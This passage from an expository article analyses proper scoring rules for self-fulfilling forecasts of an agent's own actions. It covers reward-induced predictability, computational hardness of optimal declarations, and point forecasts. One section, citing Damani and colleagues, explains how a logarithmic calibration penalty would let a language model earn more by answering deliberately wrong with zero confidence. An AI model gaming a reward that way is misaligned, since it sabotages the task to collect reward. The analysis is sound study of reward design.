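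Strictly proper rules avoid this problem. For each strategy, the truthful declaration is best, and some strategy that doesn't randomize always does at least as well as any that does. With two choices in each of three kinds of weather, the photographer has only eight strategies that don't randomize, and one of them must give the highest total.

### What merely proper rules achieve

Oka and colleagues treat the optimal declaration as though there were only one. When an agent has several, the two arguments above give a more precise result than the paper states. If a rule is proper, every agent has at least one optimal declaration that is self-fulfilling. If it is strictly proper, every optimal declaration is self-fulfilling. The converses also hold, under the same assumptions about the cap and the existence of a best report.

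Propriety is enough to make at least one optimal declaration self-fulfilling. If the rule is proper, replacing an optimal declaration with the truthful one for the strategy that goes with it cannot lower her total. The truthful declaration is therefore also optimal, and the argument about following through applies to it. If the rule is not proper, there is some q for which a false declaration pays strictly more than the truthful one. For the agent with the huge utilities and this q, the only self-fulfilling declaration is q itself, which isn't optimal.

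A merely proper rule may achieve little, as the flat fee shows. Every declaration is optimal under it. Declarations that give day a probability between 70% and 90% are self-fulfilling, because the photographer has no preference when it is cloudy, and all the others are false. The payments give her no reason to choose a true declaration, or to do on a cloudy day what her declaration would require.

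Repairing the linear rule gives a less trivial case. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general method for making a rule proper, which they call properization. When the forecaster states a belief, the repaired rule pays her as if she had made the report with the highest expected payment under the old rule, given that belief. With two outcomes, the best report under the linear rule is certainty of the more likely one. The repaired rule therefore pays the full bonus if the outcome she called more likely occurs, which gives the V-shaped curve from the opening section.

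With a bonus of 5, the photographer now gets 5 for going by day if she declared a probability above 50% for day. She still goes at night in the rain and expects 13.3, as she did when she lied under the linear rule. She also expects 13.3 if she honestly declares (0.9, 0.1), so she no longer loses anything by being honest, but she doesn't gain anything either.

Mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule, as mentioned earlier, removes the false optima. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) relies on this to assume that an agent tells the truth under any proper rule, since an infinitesimal share of a strictly proper one is enough. The assumption is sound for an agent who maximizes exactly, but a real worker may not notice such a small incentive. If 1% of the photographer's bonus followed the quadratic rule and the rest followed the repaired linear rule, declaring 99% instead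 of 90% would cost her 0.0008.

Writers define "proper" differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses it for what most of the literature calls strictly proper, and calls a flat fee "weakly proper". The meaning of the theorem "proper rules make optimal declarations self-fulfilling" therefore depends on the writer's definition.

### Does the rule have to work for every agent?

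The necessity proof allows the agent to have any scenario probabilities and any utilities. A principal who knows more about his agents may be able to rule out the agent used in the proof, and some rules that fail in general then work.

Suppose there is no external uncertainty. The photographer knows that it will be sunny, and the principal knows that she knows. Under the linear rule with α = 5, her reward is 5 times the probability she declared for the action she takes, so it can't exceed 5. She gets 5 only if she declares one action with certainty and takes it. If that action is going by day, she also gets the 10 that a sunny day is worth to her. Her only optimal declaration is therefore (1, 0), with a total of 15, and she fulfils it. If she knew it would rain, she would declare (0, 1), go at night and get 13. The same reasoning works for any number of actions and any utilities, so without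 external uncertainty every optimal declaration under the linear rule is self-fulfilling, even though the rule is improper.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent in the necessity proof needs several scenarios to produce a distribution like (0.9, 0.1). With a single scenario, an agent whose utilities outweigh the reward always takes the same action, so following her preferences can only give one action probability 1. In that case the linear rule does reward honesty, because an agent who is sure of going by day gains nothing by declaring a lower probability.

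Gneiting and Raftery define a rule as proper or strictly proper relative to a class of distributions, so honesty needs to be best only when the forecaster's belief belongs to that class. The linear rule is strictly proper relative to the certainties. The first step of the sufficiency proof requires strict propriety only relative to the distributions that the principal's agents might induce with their best strategies. These include the distributions they would induce when influenced by the rewards, as well as those they would choose unpaid.

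In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) consider a principal who knows that the true distribution belongs to some set and accepts only reports from that set. They prove that a rule is proper on the set only if it extends to a proper rule on all mixtures of its members, so he gains less freedom than one might expect. Suppose a firm knows that a worker's chance of coming by day is either 70% or 90%, and lets her choose between those two answers. Although the firm knows that 80% is impossible, its payments for the two answers must still be ones that a proper rule for the whole range from 70% to 90% could assign.

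The linear rule fits this result. If the agent declares certainty of one action, both the linear and spherical rules pay α for that action and nothing for the others. The rules differ only for declarations that an agent without external uncertainty never wants to make, so the principal could use the spherical rule at the same cost. Knowing that the agent has no external uncertainty only lets him use a formula that is easier to explain to her, and if he is wrong about this, her forecasts will be wrong too. Small mistakes do little damage. For example, when the reward is too small to change her actions, an agent with two actions who faces the linear rule claims certainty of the likelier one, so a 1% chance that she does the other makes her forecast wrong by one percentage point.

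The linear rule can also make the best declaration self-fulfilling if the firm knows enough about utilities to set a large enough bonus. The photographer broke her word in the rain because night was worth 8 more to her than day and the bonus was only 5. With a bonus of 9, she would declare (1, 0) and go by day even in the rain, since 9 exceeds 8. More generally, if the bonus exceeds the largest difference in utility between two actions for any agent in any scenario, each agent names one action and takes it in every scenario. The firm gets an accurate forecast, but only because the photographer no longer responds to the weather.

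In a related problem, the principal does need to know about the agent's utilities. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who cannot influence the event but cares what the principal decides after hearing the forecast. For example, a mayor must hold a ceremony either in a park or in a banquet hall, and a weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor books the hall. The forecaster's utility depends on the report itself, so it does not cancel when she compares two reports, and a strictly proper rule alone no longer makes her honest.

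Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 60%, and the forecaster believes it is 55%. Under the unscaled quadratic rule, reporting 60% lowers his expected payment by 0.005, so any kickback worth more than that makes lying profitable. Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's stake in the decision from his payment. If the mayor knows that the kickback is worth 0.01, she can deduct 0.01 whenever the forecast leads her to book the hall, and honesty is again his best choice. Boutilier proves that, when the principal knows the expert's utilities, every proper payment scheme is a proper scoring rule minus what the decision is worth to the expert.

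When the principal knows the utilities only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier derives limits on how much the expert can gain by lying and how far his report will be from the truth. If the mayor knew only that the kickback was worth between 0 and 0.02, she could deduct 0.01 and be wrong by at most 0.01. The forecaster could then gain at most 0.01 by lying. Under the quadratic rule, a lie of d percentage points lowers his expected reward by 2(d/100)², so he would never misstate his forecast by more than about seven points.

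## How the reward changes what the agent does

Under a strictly proper rule, the truthful declaration is the best one for any strategy. The agent can therefore put Sp in place of π in her expected total and choose only a strategy:

u(S, Sp) = Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ + G(Sp).

The double sum is the photographer's expected gross utility, and G(Sp) is her expected score when she forecasts honestly. She chooses her distribution of actions, so G is the price the principal pays for each distribution she might choose.

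Under the spherical rule, she expects a reward of α if she always takes the same action, 0.906α if she splits 90 to 10 between two actions, and 0.707α if she splits equally between them. Since all three standard rules treat the actions alike, the spherical rule rewards her for being predictable whichever action she repeats.

### Why she never gains by randomizing

Randomizing her actions makes the agent less predictable, so we would expect it not to help her. Oka and colleagues prove that some strategy without randomness does at least as well as any strategy with it. Their proof starts from any strategy and any declaration. First, they hold the declaration fixed and replace each random mix of actions with the best single action in that scenario, which can't lower the agent's total. Then they replace the declaration with a truthful one for the new strategy, which can't lower her total either.

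The shape of G gives the same result. A plan to toss a coin in cloudy weather lies halfway between two plans that don't randomize, one that uses the day when it is cloudy and one that uses the night. Its gross utility is the average of theirs, but its honest expected score is below their average because G is strictly convex. With α = 5, the two plans bring 13.33 and 12.61, which average 12.97, while the coin-tossing plan brings 12.92. In general, the strategies form a convex set whose corners are the strategies without randomness, and a convex function on such a set is greatest at a corner.

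If the photographer tossed her coin tonight, before declaring her forecast, she would expect the full 12.97, because she would already know the result. But she would do even better to skip the toss and choose the plan worth 13.33.

This leaves the weather as the only source of uncertainty in an optimal declaration. The three kinds of weather have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Her chance of going by day is the total probability of the kinds in which she goes by day, so it must be 0, 10, 20, 30, 70, 80, 90 or 100%. Declaring 50% is never optimal, whatever her preferences. If she declares it, she has made a mistake or she distinguishes more than these three kinds of weather.

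### When she stops responding to the rain

Two of the photographer's eight plans are serious candidates. Under the spherical rule, going by day except in the rain brings her 8.8 + 0.9055α, and always going by day brings her 8 + α. The plans are equally good when 0.0945α = 0.8, or α is about 8.47. Above that, she goes by day even in the rain in order to be predictable.

Always going by day lowers her gross utility by 8 when it rains, or by 0.8 on average. Most of the extra reward also comes on rainy days, when the reward rises from 0.11α to α, compared with a rise from 0.994α to α on other days.

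Both declarations are self-fulfilling when α is between 8 and about 9.06, as in the earlier example with α = 9. As α rises past the threshold of 8.47, the declaration that pays her the most jumps from 90% to 100%. No size of reward makes 95% optimal.

If we plot each plan's total against α, we get a straight line that starts at the plan's gross utility and is steeper for more predictable plans. The agent always chooses the plan with the highest line at the given α, and as α grows she can only switch to plans with steeper lines. A larger reward therefore never makes her less predictable, as measured by G, and never raises her expected gross utility. Oka and colleagues see this in simulations with eight actions and four scenarios, where agents gave positive probability to fewer actions as the reward grew.

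Dislike of risk raises the threshold, even though always going by day would bring the photographer a sure reward, because she also cares about the weather. At the threshold, following the weather brings her totals of 18.4, 13.4 and 8.9 in sun, cloud and rain, and always going by day brings 18.5, 13.5 and 8.5. The averages are equal, but always going by day leaves her with less in rain, when her total is lowest, so she needs a larger reward before she will do it. Someone who cares only about the reward may instead choose the sure one. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Under their quadratic rule, an honest report would pay him 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 50% would pay him 75 either way. If he dislikes risk enough, he will report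 50%.

### How much gross utility she can lose

The principal doesn't know her utilities, but he can limit the harm his reward does. Write V(S) for the expected gross utility of a strategy, S⁰ for the strategy she would follow unpaid, and S* for the one she follows under the reward. She prefers S* when paid, so

V(S*) + G(S*p) ≥ V(S⁰) + G(S⁰p),

and therefore

V(S⁰) − V(S*) ≤ G(S*p) − G(S⁰p).

Her expected loss can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of G. For the spherical rule with m actions, this difference is α(1 − 1/√m), which is 0.29α for two actions and 0.5α for four. It approaches α only as the number of actions grows very large. Oka and colleagues give α as the bound.

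They illustrate it with the photographer at α = 10, when she always goes by day, and report an efficiency loss of 8. That is her loss on a rainy day. Her expected gross utility falls from 8.8 to 8, a loss of 0.8, and the limit on this expected loss is 2.93. For a single day, α is the right limit under the spherical rule, because she gives up gross utility only when the difference between two rewards makes up for it, and no two rewards differ by more than α.

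Some agents come close to the limit on expected loss. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, going by day in the sun or at night in the rain is worth 5.8 to the agent, and the other combinations are worth nothing. At α = 10, her expected value plus reward is 5.8 + 7.07 = 12.87 if she follows the weather and 2.9 + 10 = 12.9 if she always goes by day, so she ignores the weather and loses 2.9. A principal who knows how an agent would behave unpaid can set a tighter limit, α − G(S⁰p). For the original photographer this limit is only 0.94 at α = 10, because she is already fairly regular.

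These losses don't leave her worse off overall. At α = 10 she expects 18, compared with 8.8 if nobody pays her.

### Comparing the three rules

The standard rules pay on different scales, so applying the same multiplier to each doesn't compare them fairly. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, suggests adjusting them so that the payment for a correct declaration of certainty is the same under every rule, and so is the payment for an even split. Let K be the payment for correct certainty, and let an even split earn nothing. The expected score from an honest declaration then runs from 0 to K under every rule, so the photographer's expected loss of gross utility can't exceed K.

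| Rule | Honest expected score at (0.9, 0.1) | K above which she ignores the rain | Reward for night after declaring day certain | K needed for "always night" to be self-fulfilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.64K | 2.22 | −3K | 2.5 |
| Spherical | 0.68K | 2.48 | −2.41K | 2.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.53K | 1.71 | minus infinity | any positive K |

The logarithmic rule pays the most for the last step from 90% to certainty, so she gives up her rainy nights at a smaller reward than under the other rules. The rules differ more when the scenario is rarer. Suppose an agent would go by day except in one scenario. If that scenario has a 10% chance, she will ignore it when doing so costs her less than 3.6K under the quadratic rule, 3.2K under the spherical rule or 4.7K under the logarithmic rule. If the chance is one in a thousand, these thresholds are 4.0K, 3.4K and 11.4K. The logarithmic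 threshold grows without limit as the scenario becomes less likely. A worker paid by that rule may therefore do best to keep to her routine in a rare emergency, even at a large cost to herself.

The logarithmic rule also makes every declaration of a single certain action self-fulfilling, however small K is. If the photographer declares "always night" for a bonus of one cent, going by day would bring her an infinite loss, so she goes at night even when it is sunny. The rule therefore severely penalizes an agent who declares carelessly. Declaring "always night" is far from optimal, though. With a bonus this small, her best declaration is still (0.9, 0.1), because the honest expected score is bounded.

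According to Decision Science News, Robert Winkler avoided the infinite penalty in 1971 by calculating penalties as if any probability below 0.001 were 0.001. This makes the rule slightly improper. An agent who thinks an action has less than about a 0.27% chance does best to declare it impossible, because the penalty if she takes it is no larger than if she had declared a 0.1% chance.

The quadratic formula printed by Oka and colleagues pays up to 2α, so it gives a stronger incentive than their spherical formula with the same α. Under the quadratic formula, the photographer goes by day in all weather once α exceeds 4.44. At α = 5, she loses 8 on a rainy day, which is more than α, but her expected loss of 0.8 is well within Oka and colleagues' bound.

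The difference between bounded and unbounded rules also matters when the forecaster can choose to fail. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train language models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model honestly states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The answer most likely to be correct therefore has the highest average reward, even though a certain failure would be easy to predict.

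A logarithmic penalty does not have this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Shrinking the logarithmic term lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids the problem if it is small enough relative to the reward for a correct answer. Doubling the quadratic penalty causes the same problem, because answers with less than a 50% chance of being correct then earn a negative reward on average.

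Rewarding predictability barely reduced accuracy in this experiment. A model trained with the quadratic term answered 62.1% of a set of multi-step factual questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

### How large the reward should be

A small reward leaves the agent's behaviour nearly unchanged but gives her little reason to forecast carefully. At α = 5 under the spherical rule, a photographer who declares 80% instead of 90% loses 0.04 out of an expected 13.33. If working out the right figure is more trouble than that is worth to her, she may as well guess. Liu and Saona make this point about forecasters in general, noting that they do best by reporting honestly under a proper rule, but that the rule may pay too little to make costly research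 worthwhile.

If the photographer could learn tonight what tomorrow's weather will be, she could follow the weather and still declare her action with certainty. This would raise her expected reward from 0.9055α to α, so at α = 5 she would pay up to 0.47 for the information. Neyman observes that all proper rules reward honest reporting but some reward information-gathering more than others, as the table shows. With the same small K, the information is worth 0.47K to her under the logarithmic rule, 0.36K under the quadratic and 0.32K under the spherical. This is also the order in which the rules lead her to abandon her rainy nights, because learning the weather early and ignoring it are two ways to earn the same extra reward.

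A meteorologist's incentive to do research grows in proportion to her payments. Liu and Saona cap the payments in their model, partly because a principal could otherwise make the incentive as large as he liked. The photographer's incentive stops growing at α = 8.47, because above that she will ignore the weather unless she learns it in advance. Early information then saves her only the 0.8 in gross utility that she would lose by ignoring it, however high α is.

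A large reward makes sense if the principal wants regular behaviour itself, perhaps to plan capacity. Suppose a bus company has 1,000 passengers with the photographer's preferences, all facing the same weather. Each accurately declares a 90% chance of travelling by day. The company still needs 1,000 seats by day and 1,000 at night, because everyone switches when it rains. If the reward is large enough for them all to declare "always day", the company needs no seats at night.

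If passengers switched for unrelated reasons, the company would gain much less from making them regular. About 900 would travel by day and 100 at night, and a reserve of about 30 seats for each would nearly always be enough. Accurate forecasts would let the company do without most of the spare capacity, without changing what anyone does.

The company can get regular behaviour for less than α per passenger by subtracting a constant from every reward. This does not change anyone's best declaration, provided that the passengers still want to take part. With α = 8.5 and a deduction of 7.6, a passenger who declares "always day" receives 0.9 if she travels by day and owes 7.6 if she travels at night. Her expected total is 8.9, slightly more than the 8.8 she would get by staying out of the scheme. Of the 0.9 she receives, 0.8 makes up for the gross utility she gives up. But the company must be able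 to collect the 7.6 from anyone who declares "always day" and then travels at night.

A large reward is a mistake if the principal needs people to respond to circumstances. An electricity supplier may want customers to use less power on evenings when supply is short, and a bonus for regular consumption would discourage them from cutting back. A firm that wants to know how its workers behave without a bonus also needs to keep the bonus small, or it will measure the effect of its own payment. The firm can use the limit on expected loss to choose α without knowing anyone's utilities. With two actions and a spherical reward of α = 1, no worker will give up more than 0.29 in expected gross utility.

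## How an agent can find her declaration, and what happens when she is wrong

The photographer can find her best declaration by comparing eight plans. In general, an agent with m actions and n scenarios has mⁿ plans that don't randomize, because she can choose any of the m actions in each scenario. But a worker who distinguishes ten kinds of weather and can come at any of 24 hours has about 63 trillion such plans. A computer checking a million per second would take about two years, which is too long for a forecast due today.

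Oka and colleagues offer a shortcut that may not find the best declaration. Under a strictly proper rule, though, it always ends at a self-fulfilling one, so the principal still gets an accurate forecast.

### Taking turns between plan and declaration

Each half of the agent's problem is easy by itself. With the declaration fixed, she can choose the best action in each scenario separately, and with the plan fixed, she should declare truthfully. The shortcut alternates between the two:

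1. Start with any declaration π.
2. Work out the rewards r(π), and in each scenario choose the action with the highest sum of gross utility and reward.
3. Work out the distribution that this plan induces. If it equals π, stop. Otherwise, make it the new π and go back to step 2.

She does all this before submitting anything. Suppose the photographer uses the spherical rule with α = 5 and starts from an 80% chance of day. Given the rewards, she plans on day when it is sunny or cloudy and night when it rains, which makes the chance of day 90%. She then tries 90%, arrives at the same plan, and stops.

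If the procedure stops, the plan induces π and uses only the best actions at the rewards r(π), which is the definition of a self-fulfilling declaration. To see that it must stop, write π₁, π₂, … for the successive declarations and S₁, S₂, … for the plans. Then

u(S₁, π₁) < u(S₁, π₂) ≤ u(S₂, π₂) < u(S₂, π₃) ≤ …

The strict inequalities hold because the truthful declaration beats a false one, and the others hold because choosing the best actions again can't lower her total. Each plan, with its truthful declaration, is therefore worth more than the plan before, so no plan can repeat. She has finitely many plans, so the procedure ends.

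On the drawing of G from the opening section, step 2 replaces the curve with its tangent at π and finds the plan that does best on the tangent. Step 3 then moves up from the tangent to the curve. Mathematicians use the same method to maximize convex functions in general. *Iterated Linear Optimization* (2020) applies it to half the squared length of a vector, which is half the honest expected score under the quadratic rule, with no gross utility added. *Projected Subgradient Ascent for Convex Maximization* (2025) treats a wider family of methods, which approach this one as their steps become very large. It proves that these methods converge to a point where the slope of the function offers no further improvement, though that point need not be the highest one.

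### Where it stops short

The photographer's result depends on where she starts. The table follows her declared probability of day under the spherical rule.

| α | First declaration | Later declarations | Total when she stops | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 100% | 17 | 17 |
| 9 | 80% | 90% | 16.95 | 17 |
| 9 | 20% | 70%, 90% | 16.95 | 17 |
| 12 | 40% | 70%, 90%, 100% | 20 | 20 |
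| 12 | 10% | 0% | 13.8 | 20 |

At α = 9, she finds the best declaration only if she starts above about 90.4%. If she starts any lower, she stops at 90%, one of the three self-fulfilling declarations found earlier for this reward, and loses very little. At α = 12, if she starts at 10%, she ends at "always night" and loses almost a third of the best total.

The procedure amounts to a game between today's self, who picks the declaration, and tomorrow's self, who picks the plan. Both receive the same payoff, u(S, π), and they take turns making their best replies. A self-fulfilling declaration and its plan are a pair in which neither player can do better by changing only her own choice. The theory of teams calls such a pair *person-by-person optimal*. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) describes this as the natural standard for teammates who cannot communicate before they play,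 and notes that being the best pair for the team is a strictly stronger requirement. The photographer's two selves can communicate, since today's self does the planning for both. She can therefore change the plan and the declaration together, though there may be too many combinations to try.

An agent can limit her shortfall by starting with an honest forecast of what she would do unpaid. Her total can only rise from there, and under the spherical rule no plan can bring it above her unpaid gross utility plus α. She therefore finishes within α − G(S⁰p) of the best total, where S⁰ is her unpaid plan. For the photographer at α = 9, that limit is 0.85, and her actual shortfall is 0.05.

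She can also run the procedure several times, starting once from her unpaid habits and once from certainty of each action, and keep the best result. That would find (1, 0) at α = 9. The extra starts don't help under the logarithmic rule, because the rule's infinite penalty lets the procedure drop actions but never bring one back. If she starts from certainty, the procedure stops immediately.

### The simulations

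Oka and colleagues tested the procedure on random agents. They gave each agent as many actions as scenarios, from four to eight of each, and made the scenarios equally likely. They drew every gross utility at random between 0 and 100, and generated 100 agents of each size. The reward was spherical, with α at 25, 50 or 100, and the procedure started from each agent's unpaid plan. To find the true optimum, they had to enumerate every plan, almost 17 million for each agent with eight actions and eight scenarios.

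The procedure always reached more than 92% of the highest expected utility and took about two passes on average. The last pass only confirms the result, so a typical agent revised her starting forecast about once. Larger rewards lowered the percentage somewhat and added passes. Oka and colleagues suggest that larger rewards move the best declaration farther from the starting point.

The 92% counts gross utility as well as reward, so it makes the procedure look better than it is when the reward is small. An agent with eight actions and eight scenarios averages about 89 just by doing what she likes best. With α = 25, honestly forecasting those habits raises her average to about 101, and no plan could raise it above 114. She therefore starts the procedure with about 89% of that limit.

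At α = 100, the procedure has more room to improve on its starting point. It starts from an honest forecast of the agent's unpaid habits, which is worth about 137 on average, while an agent who names her best single action and sticks to it averages about 164. The starting point is therefore at most about 83% of the optimum, so a result above 92% is a real improvement. That result may still be a dozen or so units of utility below the optimum. Running the procedure from the best single action as well would be a way to look for them with little extra computation.

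### Is there a fast method that always finds the best?

Oka and colleagues believed that finding the optimal strategy "must be NP-hard", but had not proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A short argument proves their conjecture. Suppose the worker has to bring one camera, and the principal wants to know which. Each camera works in only three of 3q equally likely kinds of weather. Bringing a camera that works is worth 0 to her, and bringing one that doesn't is worth −3q. The principal pays by the quadratic rule with α = 1.

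A plan that ever uses the wrong camera has an expected cost of at least 1, which is as much as the honest expected score can ever bring in, so its total is at most zero. She therefore always brings a camera that works, and her total is Σ πᵢ². No camera works in more than three of the 3q kinds of weather, so no πᵢ can exceed 1/q. Hence

Σ πᵢ² ≤ (1/q) Σ πᵢ = 1/q.

The two sides are equal only if she brings each camera she uses with probability exactly 1/q. She then uses q cameras, each in all three of its kinds of weather, and together they cover every kind of weather exactly once. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the *exact cover* problem, which is NP-hard even when every set has three members. Anyone who could quickly find her best declaration could solve exact cover by checking whether that declaration is worth 1/q.

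With six kinds of weather, q is 2. If one camera works in weather 1, 2 and 3 and another in 4, 5 and 6, she can split her declaration equally between them and earn 0.5. If her cameras instead work in {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1}, no two of them cover all six kinds of weather without overlap. She then does best by using one camera in three kinds of weather, another in two and the last in one, which earns her 0.39.

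The same construction works for the other two standard rules. The spherical score is the square root of the quadratic one, so it ranks these plans in the same order. Under the logarithmic rule, her honest expected score is at most −ln q, and again only an exact cover reaches that bound.

Researchers in another field had in effect answered the question before Oka and colleagues asked it. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest expected score is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so an agent who wants to be predictable under that rule wants low entropy. Eran Halperin and Richard Karp had studied how to assign objects to permitted classes with the least entropy, a problem that arose in inferring genetic sequences. Bonchiş and Istrate (2012), in *Improved approximation algorithms for low-density instances of the Minimum Entropy Set Cover*, credit Halperin and Karp's 2005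 paper with showing that this problem is NP-complete. If we treat the objects as equally likely scenarios and the classes as actions, the problem is the same as the camera problem without the restriction to three kinds of weather.

A later hardness result also applies to the quadratic and spherical scores. Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2008), in *Minimum Entropy Orientations*, consider a network in which every link must point to one of its two ends, and ask how to concentrate the arrows on as few points as possible. The links correspond to scenarios and the points to actions, so only two actions are acceptable in each scenario. They prove that minimizing the entropy is NP-hard even for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. They also remark that their proof needs only one property of the measure. If the largest share, the two largest together, the three largest together and so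 on are all at least as large in one distribution as in another, and at least one of these sums is larger, the measure must rate the first distribution as more concentrated. Both scores have this property.

The difficulty comes from the curve in G. If the rewards did not depend on the declaration, she could choose her action in each scenario separately. With a curved G, the value of bringing a camera in one kind of weather depends on how often she brings it in the others. Krishna, Latha and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives*, find the same contrast in problems where a decision-maker steers a population between states over time. Versions with an ordinary reward can be solved quickly. When the reward is the entropy of the population's distribution, the problem is NP-hard even for a single player with no chance events, and even if the player only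 wants to come within some fixed distance of the optimum.

In the camera problem under the logarithmic rule, a greedy agent picks the camera that works in the most kinds of weather, assigns it to all of them, and repeats this with the weather that remains. *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret, 2010) reports that this fast method comes within log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits of the lowest entropy, and that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard. The greedy agent therefore loses at most α in reward, where α multiplies the logarithmic score. This could matter to her, because with eight actions the best and worst honest expected scores differ by only about 2.1α.

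### When there are only a few actions

Finding the best declaration is hard only when there are many actions. With two, the agent can find it exactly, even when there are many scenarios. For the photographer, the gross utility of day minus that of night is 10 in sun, 0 in cloud and −8 in rain. Once she has declared, the rewards add the same amount to all three differences, and she goes by day wherever the result is positive. If the scenarios are ranked by this difference, her plan is therefore always a cut-off, with day above some point and night below it. An optimal plan must be her best reply to the rewards from declaring it, so it is also a cut-off, and with n scenarios she has only n + 1 cut-offs to check.

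| She goes by day in | Declared chance of day | Gross utility | Expected reward at α = 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weather | 0% | 1.8 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Sun | 70% | 8.8 | 6.85 | 15.65 |
| Sun and cloud | 90% | 8.8 | 8.15 | 16.95 |
| All weather | 100% | 8 | 9 | 17 |

With the four checks, she finds the total of 17 that the alternating procedure can miss. With 30 scenarios, she would check 31 cut-offs instead of about a billion plans.

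With three actions, her choices depend on the rewards only through two numbers, which are how much more the first and second actions each pay than the third. These numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane. For each scenario, three lines mark the points where she is indifferent between two of the actions. Thirty scenarios give 90 lines, which divide the plane into at most 4,096 regions, and her best plan is the same throughout a region. An optimal declaration leaves no ties, so her optimal plan belongs to one of these regions. She can therefore find it by checking at most 4,096 of her roughly 206 trillion plans.

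Hwang, Onn and Rothblum, in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration and Optimization*, prove a more general result about dividing a list of vectors into groups to maximize a convex function of the groups' sums. Here each scenario is a vector that records its probability and the utilities, and each action is a group. If the number of groups and the length of the vectors are both fixed, the running time grows only as a power of the number of vectors. Onn and Rothblum, in *Convex Combinatorial Optimization*, extend the approach to many other selection problems and confirm that it fails when the number of dimensions can grow. Oka and colleagues' conjecture is therefore no obstacle for a worker choosing between a few time slots, but an agent with hundreds of possible actions may have to settle for a good declaration rather than the best one.

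As Oka and colleagues suggest, the principal could also let people choose between a few answers for each time slot, such as "very likely", "perhaps" and "unlikely". This makes the task easier but gives up exact self-fulfilment. Suppose the photographer may declare only a 50%, 75% or 100% chance of day, with α = 5. She does best by declaring 100%, which is worth 13.30, compared with 13.23 for 75%. But she still goes at night when it rains, so the principal has to read her answer as "about 100%".

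### Wrong odds

So far the agent has known the probability of each scenario. Suppose the real chances are 50% sun, 20% cloud and 30% rain, but the photographer believes the chance of rain is only 10%. At α = 5, she declares a 90% chance of going by day. She will still do what she planned for each kind of weather, because her best action in each depends on the rewards and her utilities, not on the probabilities. But she will go by day only 70% of the time, so the firm's forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points even though she has acted in her own interest throughout.

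Her mistake costs her little. She gets 12.04, compared with the 12.21 she would have expected if she had used the right odds and declared 70%.

An error in her probabilities affects her declaration only if it moves probability between scenarios in which she acts differently. If she misjudges the chances of sun and cloud but has the chance of rain right, her declaration is still accurate, because she goes by day whether it is sunny or cloudy. Her forecast is never off by more than the probability she has assigned to the wrong scenarios.

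When she misjudges the rain in the same way at α = 9, she declares that she will certainly go by day, and she does so whatever the odds are. The firm gets a correct forecast, but with rain at 30%, she would have done better to declare 70% and follow the weather, for a total of 15.25 instead of 15. Her error therefore hurts her, whereas with the smaller reward it mainly hurts the firm.

### A scenario she did not foresee

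An agent may also meet a scenario that she left out. Oka and colleagues simulated this with eight actions and four foreseen scenarios. After each agent had made her declaration, they gave her a new scenario, again with random utilities between 0 and 100, and she chose the action with the highest sum of utility and reward. They counted the outcome as acceptable if she had given that action any positive probability, because the principal would then have prepared for it.

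As the reward grew, agents stayed within their declared actions more often, even though they declared fewer of them. Without a reward, an agent has about 3.3 different favourite actions across four random scenarios, so her favourite in a fifth is one of them about 41% of the time. An agent who has declared a single action with certainty is paid α for taking it and nothing for any other. She would keep to it in the new scenario about 37% of the time at α = 25, 62% at α = 50 and always at α = 100. A modest reward might therefore make her stay within her declaration less often if it led her to name only one action, but a large one would make her keep to whatever she named.

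Agents who used the alternating procedure stayed within their declarations more often than those who found the true optimum. Their declarations were less concentrated and left more actions on the list. A principal who worries about surprises may thus be better off if his agents don't optimize perfectly.

The test is easy to pass, however, because an action declared at 1% counts as much as one declared at 90%. The bus company in the previous section might reserve 130 night seats for its 1,000 passengers, assuming that they switch for unrelated reasons. If an unforeseen storm then makes them all travel at night, every passenger has taken an action she declared, but 870 of them have no seat.

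## Declaring a target or an average instead of a full distribution

The photographer has only two actions, so a single percentage is her whole forecast. A factory manager who forecasts next year's steel output has thousands of possible outcomes, and a full declaration would need a probability for each. Principals rarely ask for that and instead expect one number for how much the factory will produce or when a job will be finished. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition as reasons for requiring a single number.

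The principal has to say which number he wants. If a job is equally likely to take four hours or eight, its average is six hours, although it will never take six. Instead of the average, he could ask for a quantile, the level that the outcome falls below with a stated probability. The median is the 50% quantile. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, notes that people often think quantiles are easier to get from an expert than averages.

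A declared number is truthful if it equals the agreed statistic (a mean or quantile) of the outcomes that the agent's planned strategy produces. It is self-fulfilling if she also has no reason to depart from that strategy later. The same proof as before shows that if the payment makes the true number the best one to declare for any given strategy, her optimal declaration is self-fulfilling.

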